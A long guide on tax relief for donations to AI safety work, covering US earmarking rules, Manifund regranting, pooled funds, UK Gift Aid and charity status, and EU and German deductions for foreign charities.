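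Every Model A sponsor has the same weakness, although one with a few similar research projects faces fewer risks than Effective Ventures did. SparkWell and Fiscal Sponsor Directory's entry for Players Philanthropy Fund both mention a separate bank account for each project. This keeps the bookkeeping clear but doesn't make the project a separate legal entity. Under Model C, money already granted to the project is harder for the sponsor's creditors to reach, but gifts still in the sponsor's account are exposed. Before making a large gift, a donor can ask the sponsor what else it hosts, how much it holds in reserve, and whether it lets projects spend money that funders have only promised.

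## Paying individuals and new projects through regranting and pooled funds

A gift to a named person is not deductible, and sending it through a charity changes that only if the charity is free to refuse the grant. A donor who wants to support a researcher with no employer or fiscal sponsor therefore has to give up some control over who gets the money. On a regranting platform, the donor recommends a project or lets a regrantor choose one. In a pooled fund, the fund's managers choose the grants without the donor's input.

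### When a recommendation becomes an earmark

Donors earmark a gift when they reserve it for a particular recipient. In the IRS's example, people can deduct a gift to a charity for flood relief, but not one reserved for a particular family.

*Donor Control* (1999), a training text for IRS staff by Shoemaker, Kawecki and colleagues, explains that courts and the IRS consider whom the donor meant to benefit as well as the charity's control of the money. In *Peace* (1964), the IRS objected to a deduction because the donor had designated gifts to a missionary society for particular missionaries. The Tax Court allowed the deduction because the donor had meant the money to go into a common pool that the society could distribute as it wished.

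In a 1992 memorandum, the IRS refused to let donors deduct gifts they had made through a religious ministry to support seminary students' work. The students had asked for the gifts, the envelopes carried the student's name, and the ministry kept a separate account for each student. The IRS concluded that the gifts were for the students.

A charity's habits also help show whether a donor is only giving advice. Shoemaker and colleagues list signs that this is so: the charity's staff investigate the proposal themselves, it publishes guidelines on what it funds, and it tells donors that their advice isn't binding. Leading donors to expect that it will follow their advice is a bad sign, as is having nearly always followed it.

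The same text suggests that receipts state that the charity has "complete control and administration over the use of the donated funds". This wording helps but is not enough by itself, since the religious college in the IRS's 1979 ruling used a similar clause and its sponsors still lost their deductions. Donors can check their own intentions by asking whether they would want the money back if the charity turned the researcher down. If they would, the gift is an earmark.

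### How a grant through Manifund works

Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, is a 501(c)(3) public charity that runs a funding website. By late November 2026 it had sent $18 million to 520 projects, including $5.64 million through regrantors, according to Manifund. A grant usually goes through these steps:

1. The donor pays money into a Manifund account. Manifund's *Ways to give* lets donors direct it to a project, to a regrantor they trust, or to a general pool that recruits new regrantors and tops up the budgets of successful ones.
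2. An applicant posts a public proposal with a minimum amount and a deadline. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* also lets regrantors write a proposal for someone who hasn't applied. Ordinary donors can only choose among proposals that applicants have posted.
3. Donors and regrantors offer money. The project gets paid only if the offers reach the minimum before the deadline.
4. The recipient signs a grant agreement, which limits the grant to charitable purposes and rules out election campaigns and improper private benefit. It almost always rules out lobbying too.
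5. Manifund checks that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission. It can veto any grant for any reason, though it strongly defers to its regrantors' judgement.
6. Manifund pays the recipient by bank transfer.

The review and the veto support the donor's deduction, but some ways of using the site are safer than others. If a researcher sends friends a link to a page that raises money for the researcher's own salary, and the friends give only because of that link, the gifts look a lot like the seminary students' arrangement. Adding to a regrantor's budget is safer, because the donor usually doesn't know who will get the money, and so can hardly have earmarked it, and has no veto over the regrantor's grants.

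Manifund keeps 5% of donations for its own costs, so a $5,000 gift leaves $4,750 for grants. A donor who itemises anyway and saves $1,200 in tax pays a net $0.80 per dollar granted. The single donor in the earlier example, who saves only $240, pays about $1.00 because the fee cancels out the tax relief.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants in the 2025 programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and paid out $2.0 million. About three quarters were for roughly $10,000 or less. The programme's grants included $500 for emergency travel to a conference and $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety research. But five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, about 18% of the money, so a donor who funds regrantors may support established groups as well as individuals.

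The public record shows the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and often the reasons, so donors can read a regrantor's past decisions before adding to that regrantor's budget. The record can also reveal conflicts of interest. For example, one regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, disclosed that their employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Regrantors may also fund their own projects, although Manifund examines those grants more closely.

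Publicity doesn't suit every recipient. For example, someone thinking of leaving an AI company may not want their employer to read about the grant. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to use other funders.

### How a $7,200 grant led to an organisation

In October 2023, Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, had ideas for experiments that required a desk at an AI company and access to its models, but almost no engineering time. Long was unsure whether to ask for this. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, thought it absurd that such an expert should hesitate over such a small request. Becker recommended $7,200 to pay for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.

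A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. It has since raised more than $2 million from larger funders and carried out an outside welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" in the final report to Manifund.

This story comes from a Manifund fundraising appeal, and another funder might have supported Long, who was already well known in the field. But a grant of this size is hard to get from a large foundation, and five weeks' pay is too little to justify setting up a fiscal sponsorship. A regrantor who knew the researcher could make the grant without a large foundation or a fiscal sponsorship.

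### Self-funded regrantors, loans and investments

Donors with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can apply to Manifund to become self-funded regrantors. They provide the money and recommend grants, and Manifund handles the agreements and payments. Manifund hopes to attract employees of AI companies, who have often been among its best regrantors but until recently had little money they could spend.

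A self-funded regrantor's budget may count as a DAF, since the donor contributes the money and then advises on its use. If it does, the 20% tax on grants to individuals applies. Donors should settle this before contributing by asking Manifund in writing how it classifies the account and whether it will pay individuals from it. Self-funded regrantors should also not recommend grants to their own projects, even though Manifund allows this for regrantors who direct other people's money.

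Regrantors can also use their budgets to invest in companies or lend to them. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI safety fund AISTOF, arranged a $400,000 investment in Equistamp and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, according to Manifund. Manifund prefers to fund companies through investments and loans rather than grants, especially above $100,000, because it thinks this encourages careful spending.

If the company repays the loan or is acquired, the proceeds generally return to the regrantor's Manifund account. The regrantor can use the money to recommend new grants but can't withdraw it. If a $50,000 investment triples in value, the regrantor has $150,000 to give away. A private investor could keep that money but wouldn't get a charitable deduction.

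### Pooled funds

A pooled fund combines many donors' gifts, and its managers choose the grants. For years the best-known one for AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000.

EA Funds replaced it in August 2026 with the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts gifts of any size and supports individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, with grants above $300,000 expected to be rare. A donor who gives $500 can contribute to a researcher's first grant and deduct the gift, because the fund's managers choose the researcher.

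The old fund closed partly because paying individuals was difficult. *Closing the LTFF*, written by one of the fund's managers, says that grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work were often the most exciting, but took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which EA Funds is now part of. The manager began to avoid some grants because of this. The new fund can still make them, and EA Funds is working on better procedures. Donors who care about unusual projects could check the fund's reports to see how many it supports.

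The closure also shows how much control donors to a pooled fund give up. The old fund's managers decided what to do with the remaining money. They kept control of up to three quarters of it, which they planned to spend mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to the Transformative AI Fund as a starting grant of about $1 million.

The new fund has a full-time team but almost no track record. It will list most grants in a public database and publish quarterly reports, with confidential grants included only in the totals. It promises quick replies but has not yet set a deadline. In 2023, Giving What We Can judged the old fund good enough to rely on, but it doesn't extend that judgement to the new one, which it expects to evaluate in early 2027.

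The other main public fund, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, is now closed to new donations, and its last round of grants will include only gifts received by September 30, 2026. The fund opened in August 2022 and granted more than $3.5 million to organisations working on risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview. Longview closed the fund because it decided that it was better at advising major donors. People who give more than $100,000 can still use its private funds, whose reports go only to donors.

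Longview points its former donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but this is a poor choice for donors who want to fund AI safety soon. The fund used to divide its money between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that some of the money received from October 2026 onward may go to nuclear weapons policy, while the rest waits for evaluations in early 2027. Giving What We Can had hoped to finish several evaluations in 2026, but only one of the eight funders it approached was ready.

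The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is one of the smaller alternatives, and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers plan to continue making grants there part-time. In 2025 the AI Risk Mitigation Fund promised on its donation page that 100% of donations would go to AI safety projects.

### A platform for larger donors

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, is a cross between regranting and a pooled fund. Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. If several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a donor with $300,000 and another with $100,000 both want to give a project its first $40,000, they would pay $30,000 and $10,000 respectively.

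The platform is open to people who give away at least $100,000 a year. According to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, donors should also have a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. Each grant carries a 3% platform fee and a 2% evaluator fee, so a $50,000 grant costs $52,500. Rounds take place about every three months, and donors then have two months to pay.

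The tax treatment depends on which part of the platform handles the money. A non-profit receives charitable donations, while a limited liability company signs the contracts with recipients that aren't 501(c)(3)s. A donor who pays a researcher through the company probably can't deduct the payment and should confirm this before choosing the grant.

| Route | Smallest gift | Donor's control | Fee | Speed | Disclosure | Can it pay individuals? |
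|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund project page | Small gifts, but the project must reach its minimum | Suggests a project; Manifund can refuse | 5% | Days, according to Manifund | All grants public | Yes |
| Manifund regrantor's budget | Small gifts | Chooses the regrantor, not the grants | 5% | As above, once the regrantor decides | All grants public | Yes |
| Self-funded regrantor | $50,000 in 2026 | Recommends each grant; Manifund can refuse | 5% requested | As above | All grants public | Yes, but ask about the DAF rules |
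| Transformative AI Fund | Any size | None after the gift | Ask the fund | Rolling applications, no deadline for replies yet | Most grants public | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | About $50,000 a round | Chooses projects or evaluators | 5% on top | Rounds every three months | Evaluators decide who sees their reports | Yes, but probably without a deduction |

### Delegating or choosing directly

EA Funds argues that most individual donors achieve more by giving through a fund than by choosing grants themselves. These donors rarely hear about small projects, so they tend to support organisations with good publicity, which often need the money least. A fund receives thousands of applications, can coordinate with other funders, and spreads the cost of checks and payments over many grants.

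Delegating also saves time. *Lightcone Commons* recommends that donors spend about 50 hours if they choose projects directly, and about 10 if they only decide which evaluators to trust. Fifty hours is an hour for every $100 of a $5,000 gift, which few people with a job would consider worthwhile, but only an hour for every $10,000 of a $500,000 budget.

The main argument for choosing directly is that a donor may know things a fund doesn't. Someone who has worked with a researcher for three years may judge that person better than a grantmaker who has read a four-page application. EA Funds accepts that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund, and Manifund advises people not to delegate to a regrantor if they have strong views and time to investigate. Donors who choose for themselves also make the field less dependent on a few grantmakers' opinions.

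People who prefer to delegate disagree about whether to trust part-time or full-time grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund relied mostly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, and *Closing the LTFF* argues that full-time grantmaking leaves too little room to develop deep views of the field. Manifund likewise expects many part-time grantmakers to spend their first $100,000 better than a professional spends their last $100,000. The Transformative AI Fund relies on a full-time team, which should at least be able to answer applicants faster.

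The available evidence can't settle how effective regranting is. Manifund treats later funding as a return on early grants, like a rise in a company's share price, and so calculates that its regrantors' $143,000 for Timaeus grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme had cost. But this figure measures how much a later funder was willing to give, not how much the research reduced risks from AI, and almost all of it comes from one grant.

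A new fund will have the same difficulty proving itself. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. If the average grant is $50,000, a new fund's first $1 million pays for 20 grants, too few to distinguish skill from luck. A donor deciding in December 2026 has to rely mainly on the managers' stated reasons and earlier work.

For someone who gives a few thousand dollars a year, delegating is usually the sensible default. If they know a promising researcher, they can tell a regrantor about that person or encourage them to apply to a fund, without attaching money to the suggestion, so the regrantor or fund remains free to say no.

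### What recipients should check about tax

A grant may be taxable income for the researcher who receives it, even though the donor thinks of it as a gift. The answer depends on where the researcher lives and works, and on whether the local tax authority sees the payment as a scholarship, a gift or pay for services. Before setting a budget, the researcher should find out:

- whether income tax and social security contributions apply, and whether the researcher has to pay them in instalments during the year
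- whether the charity will withhold tax, especially if it is in another country
- which costs, such as computing or travel, the researcher can subtract from the taxable amount
- whether the grant affects a visa, state benefits or a student stipend.

If taxes take 25% of a grant, a researcher who needs $40,000 to live on has to ask for about $53,300. An applicant who asks for only $40,000 may run out of money three months before the end of a one-year project.

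Tax on the recipient can also outweigh the donor's tax relief. Suppose the donor who saves $1,200 gives $5,000 through a charity with a 5% fee, and the researcher pays 25% tax on the grant. The researcher keeps about $3,560, while the donor pays $3,800 after tax relief. If a direct gift would be tax-free for the researcher, the donor could give them the full $3,800 instead.

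## Giving from the United Kingdom

British tax relief on gifts has no minimum gift and no standard deduction that donations must exceed, so a £10 gift gets the same percentage top-up as a £10,000 gift. The harder part for AI safety donors is finding a recipient that qualifies, because relief applies only to gifts to UK charities and several British AI safety groups are non-profit companies without charitable status. The figures below are for the tax year from 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027.

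### Gift Aid, from declaration to refund

The donor starts by giving the charity a Gift Aid declaration. According to LITRG, the declaration must include the donor's name and address, the date, the charity's name, the gifts it covers and confirmation that the donor pays UK tax. Online, the donor may only have to tick a box. One declaration can cover future gifts and gifts from the last four years, but each charity needs its own.

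The charity reclaims basic-rate tax, which turns a £1,000 gift into £1,250. If a donation website takes a card fee out of the gift, the charity can still claim on the full amount. It can't claim on a voluntary tip to the website.

Donors who pay tax at more than 20% claim the rest of the relief themselves, either on their tax return or by asking HMRC to adjust their tax code. HMRC widens the band of income taxed at 20% by the topped-up value of the gift. For a 40% taxpayer who gives £1,000, this means £1,250 of income is taxed at 20% instead of 40%, which produces the £250 refund in the earlier example. The extra relief is limited by how much income the donor has in the 40% band. Someone who earns £60,000 has £9,730 in that band, so they get no extra relief on gifts above £7,784 in a year.

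The refund doubles for many people who earn a little over £100,000. Above that level, the personal allowance (normally the first £12,570 of income, on which people pay no tax) shrinks by £1 for every £2 of income, and it disappears at £125,140. Gift Aid donations reduce the income that HMRC uses to set the allowance. If a donor with an income of £110,000 gives £1,000, that income falls by £1,250 and the donor regains £625 of allowance, which saves another £250 at 40%. The total refund is £500, so the charity receives £1,250 and the gift costs the donor £500. At this income, the higher rate of relief applies to gifts of up to £8,000, because a gift of that size plus the top-up reduces the donor's income to £100,000.

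Scotland sets its own income tax rates, from 19% to 48%, and anyone there who pays 21% or more can claim extra relief. The table shows a £1,000 gift from donors at several tax rates.

| Donor | Refund | Donor gives up | Net cost per £1 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% taxpayer | £0 | £1,000 | £0.80 | 1.25 |
| 40% taxpayer | £250 | £750 | £0.60 | 1.67 |
| 42% taxpayer (Scotland) | £275 | £725 | £0.58 | 1.72 |
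| 45% taxpayer | £312.50 | £687.50 | £0.55 | 1.82 |
| 48% taxpayer (Scotland) | £350 | £650 | £0.52 | 1.92 |
| Income of £110,000 (outside Scotland) | £500 | £500 | £0.40 | 2.50 |

Donors can also move a gift back to the previous tax year. Suppose an engineer earned £120,000 in 2025–26, then left for a research job that pays £60,000, and gives £4,000 in December 2026. The refund is £1,000 if the engineer claims the gift for the current year and £2,000 if they claim it for 2025–26. HMRC's *HS342 Charitable giving (2026)* (2026) says the claim must be in the donor's original tax return, not an amended one. That return is due online by 31 January 2027.

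### When Gift Aid costs the donor money

Donors don't have to make up any shortfall in tax as long as their gifts in a tax year are no more than four times their income tax and capital gains tax for that year. National Insurance and VAT don't count toward this limit.

A doctoral student who lives on an untaxed stipend and ticks the Gift Aid box on a £1,000 gift could therefore owe £250. The charity would get £1,250, but the student would have paid all of it. People with a standing declaration can also end up owing tax after they retire or take a career break, because the charity continues to claim Gift Aid until they cancel the declaration.

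The gift must also be the donor's own money. Five friends can't pool £1,000 and have the one who pays 40% tax make the gift and claim the refund. Each has to give separately and sign their own declaration.

The charity can give donors small thank-you gifts. For a donation of £1,000, it can give benefits worth up to £70, which might cover a book and a lunch but not a place at an expensive conference.

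### Payroll giving and charity accounts

With payroll giving, an employer takes the donation from the employee's pay after National Insurance but before income tax. Each £1 given costs a basic-rate taxpayer 80p, a 40% taxpayer 60p and a 45% taxpayer 55p, according to *Tax relief when you donate to a charity*. The charity can't claim Gift Aid on these donations.

The forum guide *Payroll Giving (UK) or GAYE* uses the example of someone who earns £60,000 and gives £1,500 through payroll giving, which reduces their take-home pay by £900. Under Gift Aid they would give £1,200, the charity would receive £1,500 and they would claim back £300, so the cost would also be £900. Payroll giving removes the need to claim, which helps people who would forget. But the employer has to run a scheme, and the largest provider, the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), charges 4% unless the employer pays the fee.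 With the fee deducted, the charity would receive £1,440, and the donor's net cost per pound received would rise from 60p to 62.5p.

Employees can use payroll giving to support AI safety projects on the Giving What We Can platform. They look up Giving What We Can by name or charity number (1207964 for the UK charity) and name the project in a note. Without a note, Giving What We Can spends the money on its own operations. It therefore advises donors to use another method if they aren't sure their employer's system passes notes on.

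CAF also offers a Charity Account, the closest British equivalent of a small donor-advised fund. The donor pays in, CAF claims Gift Aid, and the donor later chooses which charities to support. Donors can fund the account with single payments, by direct debit or from their salary, according to CAF's *Help and support*. Two people can make donations from one account, but CAF claims Gift Aid against only one person's tax. A couple should usually choose the partner with the higher tax rate, and the money paid in must be that partner's own.

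Bunching helps British donors much less than Americans because British donors have no floor or standard deduction to overcome. An account is still useful in a year when the donor's tax rate is unusually high. Suppose someone who normally earns £60,000 gets a bonus that takes their income to £110,000. If they pay two years' gifts of £4,000 each into an account that year, they get back £4,000 in tax. If they gave £4,000 in each of two ordinary years, they would get back only £2,000 in total. They should check the account's fees and minimum payments before opening it.

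Processing fees can also reduce ordinary donations. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, reports that CAF charges GiveWell's British arm 4% of one-off online gifts, including the Gift Aid, or £50 on a £1,000 gift. The British arm charges nothing for a bank transfer.

### Gifts of shares

A donor who gives listed shares to a UK charity pays no capital gains tax and can deduct the shares' full market value from their taxable income. All of this relief goes to the donor, and the charity doesn't get a top-up.

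Suppose a donor owns £10,000 of shares that cost £2,000, pays 40% tax on income and 24% on gains, and has already used the year's tax-free allowance for gains. Selling the shares would leave £8,080. Giving them to charity instead saves £4,000 of income tax, so the gift costs £4,080, or about 41p per £1. A cash gift under Gift Aid costs the same donor 60p per £1. If the donor then gives the £4,000 tax saving under Gift Aid, the charity gets another £5,000.

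Income tax relief covers gifts of shares listed on a recognised stock exchange, shares traded on London's AIM market, and units in most ordinary investment funds. Shares in a private AI company don't qualify, although giving them to charity still avoids capital gains tax. Now that Anthropic has listed, its traded shares should qualify once the lock-up allows staff to give them to a UK charity.

The donor can use the deduction only against income from the same tax year. Someone with an income of £80,000 who gives £200,000 of shares at once wastes at least £120,000 of the deduction, and would do better to spread the gift over several years.

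A charity without a brokerage account can ask the donor to sell the shares on its behalf. The donor then keeps both reliefs, whereas an American who sold first would owe tax on the gain. HMRC's *Tax relief on gifts of land, buildings or shares* requires a written request from the charity, and the request should make clear that the donor gave it the shares before selling them. A donor who sells first and gets the request afterwards may have to pay capital gains tax.

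This procedure could be useful for AI safety donors because Giving What We Can, the field's main donation platform, accepts shares only from the United States. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, uses that platform for ordinary donations but asks people with a large gift of shares from another country to get in touch (Center on Long-Term Risk's *Donate*).

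The platform also takes cryptocurrency, but HMRC allows Gift Aid on it only after someone converts it to money. A donor who sells it personally may owe tax on the gain.

### Which AI safety organisations can be charities

In England and Wales, an organisation can be a charity only if all its purposes are charitable and benefit the public. It can't have a political purpose, which includes trying to change the law or government policy in any country. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* explains that neither the Commission nor the courts can decide whether a change in the law would benefit the public, so they can't judge whether pursuing that change is charitable.

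The Commission gives three examples. It would refuse a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, because the group's aim is to defeat government policy. It would also refuse a group set up to prevent all abortions, because the group could achieve this only by changing the law. But it would accept an environmental group that campaigns against the government's airport policy as part of broader work to protect the environment.

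By the same reasoning, a group whose purpose is to win a legal ban on training more powerful AI systems would probably not qualify as a charity. A group that exists to educate the public about AI risk could qualify, and could still campaign for such a ban when this served its educational purpose. It could put all its resources into political work for a time, as long as that didn't become its reason for existing. American law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, while British law mainly restricts the purpose of the lobbying. A British charity can never support a political party or candidate.

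AI safety charities word their purposes accordingly. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry covers the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre registered in January 2025. Its purposes are to advance education in AI safety and to protect public safety and health by contributing to the "safe development, use, governance, and regulation of AI". They include regulation as a way to protect the public, without naming any law that LISA wants to change.

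The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity since 2021, likewise describes its main purpose as education about emerging technologies. Its income in 2024 was £2.3 million, almost all from donations. According to the Charity Commission's *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry, it also makes grants to individual researchers. Donors who want to fund only these grants have to arrange the gift with the charity directly, and should ask how it handles Gift Aid.

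A non-profit company is not necessarily a charity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, is a company limited by guarantee, a form with no shareholders that many non-profits use. CLTR tells donors that it isn't a registered charity and that their gifts don't qualify for Gift Aid. ControlAI, which drafts bills and campaigns for limits on AI, is also a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, according to Idealist's *ControlAI*. A £1 gift to either organisation costs a British donor the full £1.

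A limited company can also be a registered charity, as LISA is. Donors can look for a charity number on the regulator's register, then check separately whether HMRC recognises the organisation for Gift Aid. LISA's register entry, for example, has no information about Gift Aid.

Fundraising pages can also mislead donors about tax relief. PauseAI UK, for example, has raised money on Manifund. Because Manifund is an American charity, a British taxpayer who gives there gets no UK relief, regardless of whether PauseAI UK is itself a charity.

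| Organisation | Status in Britain | Gift Aid on cash | Shares from a UK donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Charity since 2021 | Yes, through Giving What We Can | Large gifts by arrangement |
| LISA | Charity since January 2025 | Ask the charity | Ask the charity |
| Forethought | Non-profit company | Yes, through Giving What We Can | Not through the platform |
| CLTR | Non-profit company | No | No relief |
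| ControlAI | Non-profit company | No | No relief |

Donors can also use payroll giving or a charity account to support organisations available through Giving What We Can. The platform lists GovAI, a research group that studies how governments and companies should manage AI.

### How Forethought got Gift Aid

Forethought is based in Britain, but for a time American donors could get tax relief on gifts to it and British donors couldn't. It is a non-profit company rather than a UK charity, partly because it wanted to avoid the administrative costs of charity status. It has a status equivalent to a 501(c)(3), which makes it easy for American grantmakers to fund. One such grantmaker, the donation platform Every.org, collects deductible gifts from Americans and grants the money to Forethought.

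In late 2025 Forethought appealed for donations in the forum post *Forethought has room for more funding*. One reader was surprised that a British organisation could offer tax relief to Americans but not to British donors, and warned that this would put off many people who give medium-sized sums. Forethought updated the post to clarify its status and invited British donors giving more than about £25,000 to get in touch, in case it could find a way to handle their gifts.

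On 1 December 2025, Forethought announced that Giving What We Can's British charity would accept Gift Aid donations on its behalf, so Forethought didn't have to become a charity itself. A 40% taxpayer who gave £1,000 directly in November paid the full £1,000 for Forethought to receive £1,000. If the same donor gave £1,000 through the platform in December, Forethought received £1,250 before any fees, and the gift cost the donor £750 after the tax refund.

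Other non-charities could use the same solution if a UK charity will support them and the work is charitable. The charity must keep control of the money, as in the United States. GiveWell's British arm, for example, reserves the right to spend any gift on a different charitable purpose, though it has so far followed every donor's request. A charity would find it much harder to fund a campaign with a political purpose, so this route is unlikely to help ControlAI's main work.

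### Money that leaves the country

Britain ended tax relief on direct gifts to European charities in April 2024, a change that affected few people. HMRC's *Restriction of charitable reliefs to UK Charities* (2023) estimated that about 20 foreign charities had used the old rule and about 2,000 donors claimed higher-rate relief on gifts to them. A UK donor who wants relief on a gift for COAI Research in Germany now has to find a UK charity that chooses to fund it. People who pay tax in both Britain and the United States may need a fund that both countries recognise.

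A UK charity that sends money abroad must take reasonable steps to make sure the recipient uses it for purposes that are charitable under UK law. This applies to payments to foreign individuals and companies as well as charities, and a recipient's charitable status in its own country isn't enough. If HMRC isn't satisfied with the steps taken, the charity loses its tax exemption on income equal to the payment. A charity with £31,000 of exempt income that sent £7,000 abroad without proper checks would keep the exemption on only £24,000.

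The checks HMRC expects depend on the size of the payment. In the April 2026 version of its *Annex ii*, a thank-you letter is enough for a £500 payment to rebuild a church whose pastor the trustees know. For a £250,000 school building, HMRC expects a project plan and a formal agreement, with payment in stages and a right to take the money back. HMRC revised this guidance in October 2026, adding sections on paying individuals and on keeping checks in proportion, according to the update log of *Detailed tax guidance for charities* (2013).

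These checks help explain why charities may set a minimum or charge a fee for passing a gift on to a foreign organisation. Repeat grants are easier because trustees can generally rely on their own review of the recipient if they did it within the last year.

### Anti-abuse rules from April 2026

Since 6 April 2026, donors can lose their tax relief more easily if they get financial help from a charity in connection with a gift. HMRC, which calls such a gift a "tainted donation", now looks at the outcome rather than at whether the donor meant to gain a financial advantage. Any "financial assistance" to the donor or someone connected with them can be enough to taint the gift, including a loan, a guarantee or an investment.

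An arrangement can count as financial assistance even if its terms are entirely commercial. In an example from HMRC's *Annex viii A* (2026), someone gives £20,000 on the understanding that the charity will lend them £60,000 at a market rate of interest. The same problem could arise if the founder of an AI safety start-up gave to a charity that had agreed to invest in the company.

HMRC can reclaim tax relief years after a gift. In another example, a 40% taxpayer gives £10,000 on the understanding that the charity will lend him money if he ever needs it. When he takes the loan a few years later, he has to repay the £2,500 of relief he claimed, with interest.

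Normal pay for work is exempt, so a researcher can give £500 to a charity that also pays them the market rate of £150 to run a training session. Research grants aren't on HMRC's list of financial assistance, but the list isn't complete, so anyone who hopes for a grant from a charity they support should keep the gift and the application separate.

In *Legislation to introduce changes to charity tax rules* (2025), HMRC expects these changes to affect only a small number of people and not to affect genuine gifts. The document also describes new rules for charities, which must now make all their investments for the charity's benefit and not to avoid tax, and must pay tax on any legacies they don't spend on charitable purposes.

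## Giving from Germany, the Netherlands, France and other European countries

Donors in continental Europe can usually get tax relief on gifts to a charity in their own country, but few AI safety organisations have charitable status there. COAI Research in Germany and PauseAI Global in the Netherlands are two that do. To get tax relief on gifts to other organisations, donors have to rely on an EU rule about foreign charities, on a domestic charity that passes money abroad, or on the Dutch practice of recognising charities from any country.

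### The Persche rule

In *Hein Persche v Finanzamt Lüdenscheid* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a member state can't restrict tax relief to domestic charities without letting the donor show that a charity elsewhere in the EU meets the same conditions. Persche, a German donor, had given goods worth €18,180 to a retirement and children's home in Portugal in 2003. The German tax office refused the deduction because the home was not in Germany and had not issued a German receipt.

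Germany, Spain and France had argued that domestic charities save the state money by taking over some of its tasks, and that a tax office can't properly check a charity abroad. The court replied that lost tax revenue doesn't justify restricting the movement of capital. It also noted that Germany rarely inspects its own charities on site.

The judgment still leaves member states a lot of freedom. Each state decides which purposes deserve relief, and none has to accept another state's view of what a charity is. The tax office can demand whatever proof it considers necessary and refuse the deduction if the donor doesn't supply it. It may ask the other country's authorities for help but doesn't have to. The charity can decide that preparing and translating documents for foreign donors isn't worth the cost.

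Claiming tax relief on a small gift to a foreign charity often isn't worth the expense. A donor with a marginal tax rate of 42% saves €420 on a gift of €1,000. If translating the charity's statutes and accounts costs €450, the donor loses money by claiming the relief, even if the tax office grants it. The OECD found that in countries that decide case by case, tax offices keep no record of their decisions, so the next donor has to start again. Other countries, including Austria, Ireland and Sweden, require the foreign charity itself to register or prove that it qualifies. Later donors can then rely on its status, but very few charities have gone through the process.

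Some countries didn't apply the rule at all. In 2020 the OECD listed Portugal and Romania as not complying, so a Portuguese donor could not have deducted a similar gift to a home in Germany. *Tax-Advantaged Donations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, relays supporters' reports that some donors in Denmark and France have received relief on gifts to charities in other EU countries, while donors in Austria still face obstacles.

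The judgment is little help to donors who want to support American or British charities. It allows a state to refuse relief for a charity outside the EU if the state can't get the information it needs, for example because the charity's country has no duty to provide it. This has applied to British charities since Brexit.

### Germany

German donors can deduct gifts of up to 20% of their income each year and carry any excess forward, according to *Taxation of charity donations to EU public benefit organisations in Germany*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. After the deduction, a €1,000 gift costs €580 for a donor with a marginal tax rate of 42% and €700 for one with a rate of 30%. These figures exclude the solidarity surcharge and church tax, which increase the saving for donors who pay them.

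For a gift of up to €300, a bank record is enough proof. Above that, the donor generally needs a receipt on the official German form.

COAI Research is the clearest choice for a German donor who wants to fund AI safety. Donors fill in a form on its website, and it emails them its bank details within a few days, then sends the official receipt once the money arrives. Donors who want to deduct the gift for 2026 should therefore start well before the end of December.

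Effektiv Spenden is a German donation platform that issues receipts for gifts to charities around the world. It began in 2019 and mainly promotes work on global health, climate change and animal welfare, according to the EA Forum's *Effektiv-Spenden.org*. It also seems to have a fund for the long-term future. One German donor, Rassmann, reports giving it about 30% of a year's donations. Donors should check what the fund currently supports, because such funds often split their money among AI, pandemic and nuclear risks.

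The German-language platform bcause lists a Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks, including advanced AI, war and pandemics. Donors should ask bcause whether they will get a German donation receipt.

#### Gifts to charities outside Germany

PwC's *Donations to EU charities deductible* reports that the German finance ministry told tax offices to follow the Persche judgment. But the conditions for deducting a gift to a foreign charity are strict. CMS explains that the tax office must be able to tell from the charity's statutes alone that it would qualify in Germany. The statutes must also reserve the charity's assets for charitable purposes if it closes.

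The activities must also either support people who live in Germany or be capable of improving Germany's reputation abroad. German charities are presumed to meet this condition, but foreign ones must prove that they do, and CMS questions how anyone could. For example, an institute in Vienna that studies deceptive behaviour in language models would have trouble showing that its work could improve Germany's reputation.

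The donor may also need to supply the charity's annual report. Germany's top tax court, the Bundesfinanzhof, ruled in *Spendenabzug bei Zuwendungen an eine im EU-/EWR-Ausland ansässige Stiftung* (2015) that tax offices may ask for a report that a foundation has already filed with its own regulator.

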